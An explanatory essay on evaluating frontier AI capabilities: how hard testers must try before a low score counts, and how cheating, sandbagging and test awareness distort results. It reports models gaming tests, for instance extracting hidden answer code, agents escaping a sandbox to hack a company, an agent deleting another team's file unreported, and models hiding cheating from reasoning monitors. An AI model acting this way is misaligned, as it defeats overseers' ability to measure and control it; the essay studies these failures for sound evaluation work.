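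That conclusion does not extend to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI outperformed those without it on seven of eight biology benchmarks. The conclusion also does not cover experts, because the laboratory trial did not include them. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that such trials might underestimate what a model can do in the real world, because the results also depend on how well participants use the model. For example, 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image to ask for help with an experiment.

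The result also describes models that are now well out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the participants' conversations and notebooks. On one of the core tasks, the original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing suitable materials, but only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Bad advice may therefore have caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger uplift.

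Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, separately from individual releases, to check whether the quicker tests developers run on each model are still a good guide. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, though Righetti thinks later ones could be faster.

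## How hard must evaluators try before a low score counts?

Even hundreds of failed runs show only that the model fails with the prompt, tools and budget the evaluators used, and someone else might give it a better setup after its release. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a capability unless the evaluators tried about as hard as the people they are worried about would.

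### Ways to raise a score without a new model

Elicitation can make a large difference. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research in which it improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The main methods differ in what they cost and in who could use them after a model's release:

| Method | Main cost | Who could use it after release |
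|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Hours or days of staff time | Anyone who can send the model messages |
| Tools and a better harness | Engineering time, but only once if someone publishes the result | Anyone who can connect software to the model |
| Many attempts, keeping the best | Rises with the number of attempts | Anyone who can pay and can recognise a success |
| More computation per attempt | Tokens | Anyone who can pay |
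| Further training | Good examples or a way to score answers, specialist skill, computing power | The developer, customers of a fine-tuning service, and anyone who downloads or steals the weights |

A more elaborate harness does not always raise a model's score. When METR (2024) tested the same model in several harnesses, the model did noticeably worse in two well-known open-source ones than in METR's own very basic one. Evaluators who pick a popular harness without checking it may lower the score by accident.

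In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models answer the same question repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, this raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Some of the larger gain may come from lucky guesses, but an attacker who can see whether an attack has worked is closer to the situation with feedback.

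Even long runs can be cheap. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost the institute about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing many tasks several times each is still expensive, but someone who needs only one success could easily afford a few dozen runs.

### The Naptime project

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security holes, gave an early demonstration of weak elicitation. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs, and reported that no language model did very well on that part. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought these tests were unrealistically hard because the models had to read an entire program and answer without writing out any reasoning.

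The Naptime project let models reason in writing, run code and use a debugger. It also gave them up to 20 separate attempts, and a program checked each one. Barnett and Thiergart took their example of a better harness from this project. On one group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00. On another, the best score by any model rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

Extra attempts explain only a small part of the first improvement. When Glazunov and Brand gave GPT-4 Turbo 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.71 for a single attempt in Naptime. The second improvement is overstated because some of those tests had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in Naptime and 0.32 with 20 attempts at the original prompt.

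The new tools raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the first group of tests only from 0.19 to 0.21, but this older model may still have had the ability. Gemini 1.5 Flash, another of the weaker models, scored 0.26 in Naptime at first, then 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying what kind of solution the task required. They expected that GPT-3.5 Turbo would have improved in the same way.

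Naptime clearly refutes the claim that the models could not do these tests. Meta had also concluded that the models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence, and this may well have been true. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought the models needed substantial progress before they would make much difference to professional security researchers.

Evaluators can catch some elicitation failures by reading what the model did. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests, in which researchers found both refusals and faulty tool use.

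### Abilities locked behind a password

Further training can reach abilities that no prompt seems to bring out. To test how reliably it does so, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created models with known hidden abilities. They trained each model to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by training the model further without the password.

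On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

Examples from a weaker model, which were often wrong, worked much less well. The locked models stayed well below their full performance however many of these examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company trained the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

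Evaluators without good examples can instead reward the model whenever it gets an answer right, a form of reinforcement learning. This often worked too, but only if the model could already get some answers right. On mathematics, the locked models imitated a very weak model, so there were few correct answers to reward and the method recovered much less.

These results are encouraging for evaluators who can produce good examples, but abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to bring out. The researchers had trained the models to be good at the tasks before hiding the ability, which probably made it easier to recover. In a small experiment, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the models had learned to hide an ability from the start of training.

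Examples from human experts might also be the wrong ones to train a model on. According to the essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, AI agents doing research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one that had found its own way of working.

Further training may teach a model new abilities instead of revealing old ones. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. A model that translates French words when asked to act as a translator has the ability, but a model that needs a French dictionary in its prompt does not. When evaluators want to rule out a capability, this distinction matters less than whether attackers could do the same training.

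### Larger budgets

In METR's 2024 experiments, agents' performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, the budget METR gave them. Two years later, that budget would be far too small for many tasks. In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. On about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

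McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, then looked at other fields. They compared scores at the budgets that testers usually allow with scores at much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
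| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench most clearly shows no benefit from longer attempts, but all ten models the institute tested on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

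Longer tasks need larger token budgets. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

The same research estimates the length of cyber task that the best models have an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure seems to be an extrapolation, since UK AISI says the longest task in its suite takes 12 hours. But even a much smaller increase could push a model over a threshold.

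Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's, and evaluators who see only the final score cannot tell.

### What AISI and METR fix beforehand

UK AISI's structured protocol is a checklist for elicitation experiments. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a pilot study. They tune the model on one set of tasks and test it on a separate set. They also look for and fix egregious failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try prompting techniques that might help. They report both the methods that worked and those that failed, so colleagues do not repeat the failures.

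AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms. This is realistic, but two careful teams could follow the checklist and still put in very different amounts of effort.

METR's example protocol of March 2024 is closer to a commitment that outsiders could check. It is old by the standards of the field, but NAAIMES (2026), the network of government testing bodies, still refers readers to it for tests of agents. METR wanted a small team to be able to carry it out in about a month for less than $2 million. It fixes several things in advance:

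- **Tasks.** Evaluators improve the agent on a development set and then measure it on a separate test set.
- **Budget.** The agent gets computation worth at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task.
- **Runs.** If evaluators need to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, they repeat the tasks until the confidence interval is below it, with a correction for stopping early. Otherwise they treat the model as above the threshold.
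- **Scoring.** They combine the results into one number, a time horizon in hours.

The budget rule still works well because it gives longer tasks more computation. If an expert costs $100 an hour, a one-hour task gets $200 of computation, about 20 times the average cost of AISI's runs.

Under METR's accompanying guidelines (METR, 2024), evaluators look at the agent's failures on the development set and sort them by how easy they would be to fix. "Spurious" failures include software bugs, refusals, and giving up with most of the budget unused. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical idea, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

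Evaluators may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they may also stop after addressing the five most important. If a spurious failure then occurs on the test set, they must fix it and rerun the task, fix it and continue the run, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures as they are.

This procedure reduces the temptation to find nothing, because evaluators can use their discretion to raise the score but not to lower it. They also have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, and METR would ideally have another team try to improve it. Sorting the failures still takes judgement, because an agent that gives up early might not have tried hard enough, or it might have correctly worked out that it could not do the task. METR had not yet carried out a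 full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It also warns in its overview of the guidelines that correcting failures may take a lot of work.

### Leaving a margin for later improvements

A model may improve after the test, even if evaluators elicited its capabilities well. METR therefore raises the score by a margin before comparing it with the threshold.

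The tasks fall into seven levels, from 0 to 6. A task at level k takes a person between 4ᵏ and 4ᵏ⁺¹ minutes, so level 0 covers one to four minutes and level 6 covers about 64 to 256 hours of work. Evaluators calculate the average success rate at each level and add up the seven rates to get a total, L. The time horizon in hours is then

H = 4ᴸ / 60

METR gives the example of an agent with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero on the last two. These add up to 3.34, which gives a time horizon of 1.7 hours. If the developer expected better elicitation to add ten percentage points on each of the five hardest levels over the next six months, the sum would rise by 0.5. The time horizon quadruples each time the sum rises by one, so it would double to 3.4 hours. If the threshold were three hours, the agent would exceed it only with this margin included.

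METR tried to measure how large the margin should be, using versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's further training had raised the success rate of a basic agent from 5% to about 30%. METR then added better tools, changed the prompts and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve a model that has already been competently trained to act as an agent.

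Eight points would be too small a margin, however. Each success rate had an error of about six points either way, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could have been around 16 points. METR also had only limited access for fine-tuning and did not try several obvious methods. A developer who wants a cautious margin should use the upper end of the estimated range and repeat the measurement for each new generation of models.

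A developer could also express the margin in training compute. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel measure a later improvement by how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. A single margin could then cover both better elicitation and a larger model. But if elicitation can have the same effect as five to twenty times more compute, as AISI reports, a fourfold margin might not cover even one good new method.

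### Frozen procedures and open-ended effort

Evaluators who run the same procedure on every model can compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum lists consistent testing protocols and proper elicitation among the things that make an assessment valid. The two can conflict, because a procedure that suited an older model may not bring out everything a newer one can do.

ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its cyber tests to keep results comparable, although it knows that they succeed less often as a result. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. The cap therefore makes sense for charting progress, but a developer could not use the capped score to rule out an ability that appears at 50 million tokens.

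The token cap also distorts comparisons between older and newer models, because it lowers newer models' scores more. UK AISI found that its estimated trend for the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

Open-ended effort finds more but has no natural end, because evaluators can always try another prompt. METR thinks that if a developer's team cannot greatly improve a model in a month, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else could do so without a large effort. It concedes that the team might have missed a simple trick, and that progress in the field might later make the improvement easy.

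Evaluators can run the frozen procedure first, for comparison, and then try to raise the model's score under a stopping rule they have fixed in advance. A safety decision should depend on the higher of the two scores.

### A combined rule

A protocol could require evaluators to do all of the following before they report a negative result:

1. **Minimum effort.** They use a version of the model without refusals, the best harness they can get, further training if attackers could do it, and at least a stated number of weeks and tokens.
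2. **Plateau.** They continue until two further rounds of elicitation, and a doubling of the token budget, each raise the score by less than a stated amount.
3. **Positive control.** Using the same methods and the same amount of effort, they recover an ability that someone else has hidden in a copy of the model.

If evaluators run out of time or money before they have tried hard enough for a low score to count, they report that they have not ruled out the ability. This follows METR's approach to confidence intervals, in which evaluators who cannot afford more runs must treat the model as above the threshold.

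The minimum effort should depend on whom the evaluators stand in for. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. The contractors could not match everyone who works on openly available models, but they can read what those people publish and repeat the test as methods improve. Repeating the test may come too late if the developer has already released the weights, because released weights cannot be taken back.

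The rule needs a plateau as well as a minimum number of weeks, because a team might spend all of those weeks on a poor harness.

McFadyen and colleagues offer a measure that evaluators could use for token budgets. They subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301). The result is the gain, in percentage points, that a tenfold increase in the budget would bring at the current rate. They call growth weak if this gain is less than one point.

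Random variation can easily decide whether a curve meets this standard. AISI's cyber suite has 71 tasks with five runs each, or 355 runs. If one run succeeds for the first time in the second half of the budget, the score rises by 0.28 points, which the formula converts to 0.94 points for a tenfold increase in budget. If two runs do, the figure is 1.9, and the curve counts as rising instead of flat. Even with only one late success, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that succeed late is about 1.3%, equivalent to 4.4 points for a tenfold increase. Evaluators should apply the standard to this upper bound, though meeting it would then require many more runs.

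McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can also flatten because of time limits, caps on the number of steps or poor handling of long transcripts. Progress can also come late, as it did on the tasks that models solved only after 10 million tokens. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a larger budget stops helping a model solve harder tasks, but this also depends on the rest of the setup being sound.

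UK AISI describes another guide to the right budget, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost per success usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. Evaluators can set the budget near the lowest point. The measure doesn't help with the clearest negative results, where every attempt fails, because there are no successes to divide by.

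The positive control guards against broken test harnesses and incompetent elicitation. METR suggests checking the whole procedure on a reference model with a known level of ability, and perhaps on one whose ability is locked behind a password. The evaluators should not know the password or, ideally, which copy is locked. If they recover the hidden ability in the locked copy but find nothing in the ordinary one, the ordinary copy's low score is much more convincing.

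One recovery is still weak evidence about how often the procedure works. If evaluators recover n hidden abilities out of n, the 95% lower bound on their detection probability is 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 5% after one success, 55% after five and 74% after ten. To show a detection probability of at least 90%, they would need 29 recoveries without a miss.

Even 29 recoveries would show only that the procedure works on abilities hidden in that way. Greenblatt and colleagues say their locked models are a poor test of prompting methods because they made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts. Testing on these models also doesn't measure what a better harness would add. If no available model has the dangerous ability, evaluators have to lock a related ability behind a password and argue that the dangerous one would be no harder to find. A model that deliberately underperforms could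 also defeat the control.

### Testers with little time or access

Outside evaluators often have too little time to follow such a rule. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 and could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities, because small changes to the harness had already improved performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

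A calculation shows how time and access affect the detection probability. Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a team with full access has a 40% chance of bringing it out in each week of work. Suppose also that in half of such cases, only fine-tuning would bring it out. The table gives the detection probability. It also gives the probability evaluators should assign to the model having the ability if they find nothing, assuming they started at 30%.

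| Time | With fine-tuning | Without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 40% detection, 20% suspicion left | 20% detection, 26% suspicion left |
| Four weeks | 87% detection, 5% suspicion left | 44% detection, 19% suspicion left |

On these assumptions, four weeks of testing without fine-tuning are worth only slightly more than one week with it. More time would not solve the problem, because without fine-tuning the chance of detecting the capability can never exceed 50%. The figures are invented, but there would be a similar limit whenever attackers could use a method that testers could not.

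Smaller restrictions on testers' access also matter. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how fast testers can query a model may leave them with too few runs for a statistically useful result. Testers who can read the model's written reasoning can more easily tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. If they can also see the developer's results and methods, they can look for what the developer missed instead of repeating its work.

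Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. At the lowest, testers can only send queries and read the output, which gives them little information about the model. At the middle level, they can see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information. At the highest, they can examine the model fully and fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues think the lowest level might be enough for a minor update, and recommend considering the highest when capabilities have jumped or a release depends on the result.

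Developers have some reason to be cautious, since outsiders with deep access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the weights. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk, for example by letting testers fine-tune and inspect a model through a controlled interface without holding a copy. Until developers routinely offer this, an outside team with only a week of chat access can usefully report any dangerous ability it finds, but it should not certify that the model has none.

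## What does a score mean when the model cheats or knows it is being tested?

Even with plenty of time, full access and a good harness, evaluators learn about an ability only if the model attempts the task as they intended, and recent models often don't. A model may cheat by reaching the required result without doing the task, in which case its success doesn't show that it has the ability. It may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so evaluators can't conclude from a failure that it lacks the ability. A model would usually sandbag only if it had some evaluation awareness, meaning it recognised that it was being tested.

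Cheating can make a negative result misleading. Evaluators who spot a cheating run usually mark it as a failure, so a model that cheats often can get a low score even if it could have done many of the tasks honestly. Cheating that evaluators miss raises the score, which errs on the side of caution.

### Scoring a run in which the model cheated

METR (2026) counts a run as cheating when the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, and reviewers find 30 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 40 runs with cheating. The agent's success rate is 30% if evaluators count the cheating runs as failures, 70% if they count them as successes, and 50% if they discard them.

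Nobody knows what the agent would have done in those 40 runs if cheating had been impossible. It might have failed them all or completed them all, so its honest success rate could be from 30% to 70%. Discarding the runs means assuming that the agent would have done as well in them as in the other 60. That assumption is probably too generous, because agents tend to cheat when a task is hard. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises a study of internal models at four AI companies, in which agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them.

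Whether an exploit should count against a model also depends on what claim the test is meant to support. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, that gives credit only if the model breaks in through the security hole the designers chose. That rule makes sense for measuring skill at a set exercise, but a model that finds an unplanned way in has still broken in. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A scorer would have to call that cheating, but it is strong evidence that the agents can carry out cyberattacks.

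### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, in this case the length of software task the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

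The model exploited the tests so often that METR could not get a usable result. On one task, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden checks. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR did not publish a cheating rate, but it had detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in its usual harness. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating runs:

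| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The effect is so large because METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 10 hours. If the model also cheated in another 35% of its runs on the 16-hour tasks, and the evaluators counted those as successes, its success rate there would rise to 75%.

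The odds of success now fall only from 9 to 1 on one-hour tasks to 3 to 1 on 16-hour tasks. Making the tasks 16 times longer cuts the odds by a factor of three, so the odds would reach 1 to 1 when the tasks were 16 times longer again. That puts the time horizon at 256 hours, although the evaluators never set a task longer than 16 hours.

METR does not trust its tasks to measure a horizon as long as 270 hours. Discarding the cheating runs doesn't give a reliable estimate either, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. This helps explain why the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

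METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, and OpenAI's own tests put the model below even the lower High threshold. But METR's main test did little to support it, so a reader who distrusts OpenAI's benchmarks, or expects a break in the trend, has no independent measurement to rely on.

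OpenAI suggested that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. Its own monitoring supports the persistence explanation. In simulations of coding work inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking, though the rates were low. OpenAI also found that such behaviour can become more pronounced when the instructions stress persistence. Instruction following is a less convincing explanation, because what METR counts as cheating includes using strategies that the task disallows.

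METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can also affect how often models cheat, so another evaluator might have found a different rate in the same model.

### A rule for cheating runs

METR's existing rule was to count cheating runs as failures. If it had simply followed that rule, it would have reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours. METR was right not to rely on that figure, but it had to decide this after seeing the results. A developer that preferred a low number could have reported 11.3 hours and truthfully said it had followed its protocol.

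A protocol therefore needs an outcome called "uninterpretable", and a condition for using it, as well as a scoring rule. Evaluators could do the following:

1. Before the test, they define cheating with examples, and choose reviewers who will label runs without knowing how the labels affect the result.
2. After the test, they calculate the score twice, counting cheating runs first as failures and then as successes.
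3. They rule out the ability only if the upper confidence bound is below the threshold even when cheating runs count as successes.
4. If the conclusion depends on how they count the cheating runs, they fix the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, up to a limit set in advance. If it still depends on this, they report the result as uninterpretable.

METR's November 2025 test of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, shows that a test can support a conclusion even when the model cheats. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR read these and confirmed cheating in 14. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also made a much more generous estimate, counting the cheating runs as successes and leaving out seven faulty tasks. This gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR considered even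 a 20-hour horizon too short for the catastrophic scenarios it was assessing, so its conclusion did not depend on how it treated the cheating.

Counting cheating runs as successes also makes the rule-out less sensitive to mistakes in detection. If reviewers miss a successful cheat, it still counts as a success and cannot produce a false rule-out. Missing a failed attempt to cheat is worse, because the run will look like an ordinary failure even though the agent may have spent its whole budget on the shortcut when it could have done the task honestly.

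If a test result can't be interpreted, the ability should not count as ruled out. Otherwise a developer could avoid a threshold by releasing a model that cheats too much for anyone to measure the ability. The developer could still argue from other evidence, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it should then say that ruling out the ability depends on that evidence.

### How much cheating varies between models

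The UK institute has checked its cybersecurity tests for the same problem. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI thinks training methods substantially affect cheating.

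In one case, AISI accidentally misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Checking beforehand that every task is solvable would prevent some of this cheating and some false failures.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, and each model's result is an average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

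OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, cheated most often.

With differences this large, the scoring rule can decide which model looks most capable. The table takes three of Gray Swan's cheating rates and combines them with invented rates of honest success on some capability test:

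| Cheating rate | Honest successes | Score if cheating is a failure | Score if discarded | Score if a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| 8.0% | 58% | 58% | 63% | 66% |
| 62.8% | 25% | 25% | 67% | 88% |

The model that comes last when cheating counts as failure comes first under both of the other rules. Even the 8% rate is enough to reorder two models with similar scores. Gray Swan's rates may not carry over to capability tests, which use different tasks and instructions. Evaluators should therefore measure the cheating rate on their own test and publish it beside the score.

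GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking similarly depends on which of METR's estimates is used. Transformer's comparison put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours. An estimate of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both, unless their scores also rose a great deal under the more generous rule.

### The GPT-5 assessment

Sandbagging can be harder to detect than cheating, which leaves an apparent success or a suspicious action for reviewers to examine. A sandbagged run may look exactly like one in which the model tried and failed, and more runs would not reveal the difference if the model sandbags in all of them.

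METR tried to address this in its assessment of GPT-5, published in August 2025. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, METR spent three weeks on the assessment and estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes. It tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to survive and spread on its own, or to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities.

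Part of the evidence came from reasoning traces, the model's written reasoning. METR used another AI model to screen 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But GPT-5 sometimes wrote about being in a test, and even changed its approach according to the kind of evaluation. It correctly named METR and the task in one run but guessed wrongly in others.

METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about how it had trained the model and what its staff knew. OpenAI published a summary:

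| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged GPT-5 to hide relevant information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| GPT-5 was not much better at sandbagging or sabotage than earlier models | The measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning traces harder to monitor than METR would assume |
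| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting the main results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance |

Together these make a reasonable case that GPT-5 did not mislead METR by deliberately underperforming. To do so, it would have needed to underperform by about the right amount to stay on the expected trend, without revealing this in writing. METR thought this would take an unlikely jump in ability. But it also admitted that it had taken no rigorous countermeasures, and that a capable enough model could undermine such tests.

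### What the argument takes for granted

The argument depends most on the assumption that a sandbagging model would write about the sandbagging in its reasoning. METR has some grounds for this, because the leading companies' best models in early 2026 could not reason at length without writing the reasoning down. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from that reasoning that the model had used it.

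AISI's results are less encouraging, because models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. But a model may be able to take a shortcut with little reasoning, while it probably needs a lot to keep its score believable across many tasks. AISI's findings therefore give more reason to doubt that reasoning traces reveal cheating than to doubt that they reveal elaborate sandbagging. Simpler sandbagging, such as giving up early on dangerous-looking tasks, might not need much written reasoning.

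Someone also has to notice what the model writes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked 51 transcripts with a monitor that had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. It flagged seven, all false alarms. If the monitor would catch real sandbagging equally often, and the transcripts were a random sample, finding no sandbagging in them would rule out a rate above about 7%, at 95% confidence. That is good enough for most purposes, since a model would probably have to sandbag more often than that to hide a large difference in ability. The calculation does not hold if the sandbagging never appears in the text.

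The assurances depend on OpenAI's knowledge and candour. METR stated in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report that it had not independently verified the answers and was assuming they were true. An assurance of "no direct training pressure" also leaves room for indirect pressure, for example if training rewards good results and the model gets better results when its reasoning looks innocent. And a company can honestly say that it knows of no contrary evidence if nobody has looked for any. Sato, answering a question about the GPT-5 report on an online forum, wrote that METR had removed some of the checklist's details and specific language from the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how precisely OpenAI answered.

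Finally, METR assumes that abilities follow a trend. A result that fits the trend is good evidence that the model is not hiding a sudden leap in ability. It is weaker evidence if several generations of models have underperformed to a similar degree, because then the trend itself would be too low. METR thinks earlier models could not do this, which is plausible for 2025 but will become harder to assume as models improve.

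### Evaluation awareness in recent system cards

A model can recognise a test and still try its best, so awareness alone does not invalidate a low score. But a model that recognises a test can also treat it differently from real use, which removes one reason to trust the score. METR warned in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that capable models may hold back on evaluations.

In OpenAI's June 2026 system card, Apollo Research reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI also measured "metagaming", its term for any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and found slightly more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. These results are compatible because the tasks were different and metagaming is a broader category, but a developer that published only one of them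 could give a misleading impression.

Neither finding shows how aware the model is of being tested. Apollo's figure is ambiguous because a model that mentions tests less often may be recognising them less often, or may have stopped putting the thought into words. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations with a lot of metagaming like evaluations whose questions the model saw in training. To apply this to a negative result, evaluators could separately report the failures in which the model mentioned a test. If the model succeeds much less often when it mentions a test, they have a reason to investigate, although models may also be more likely to suspect a test when a task is unusually hard.

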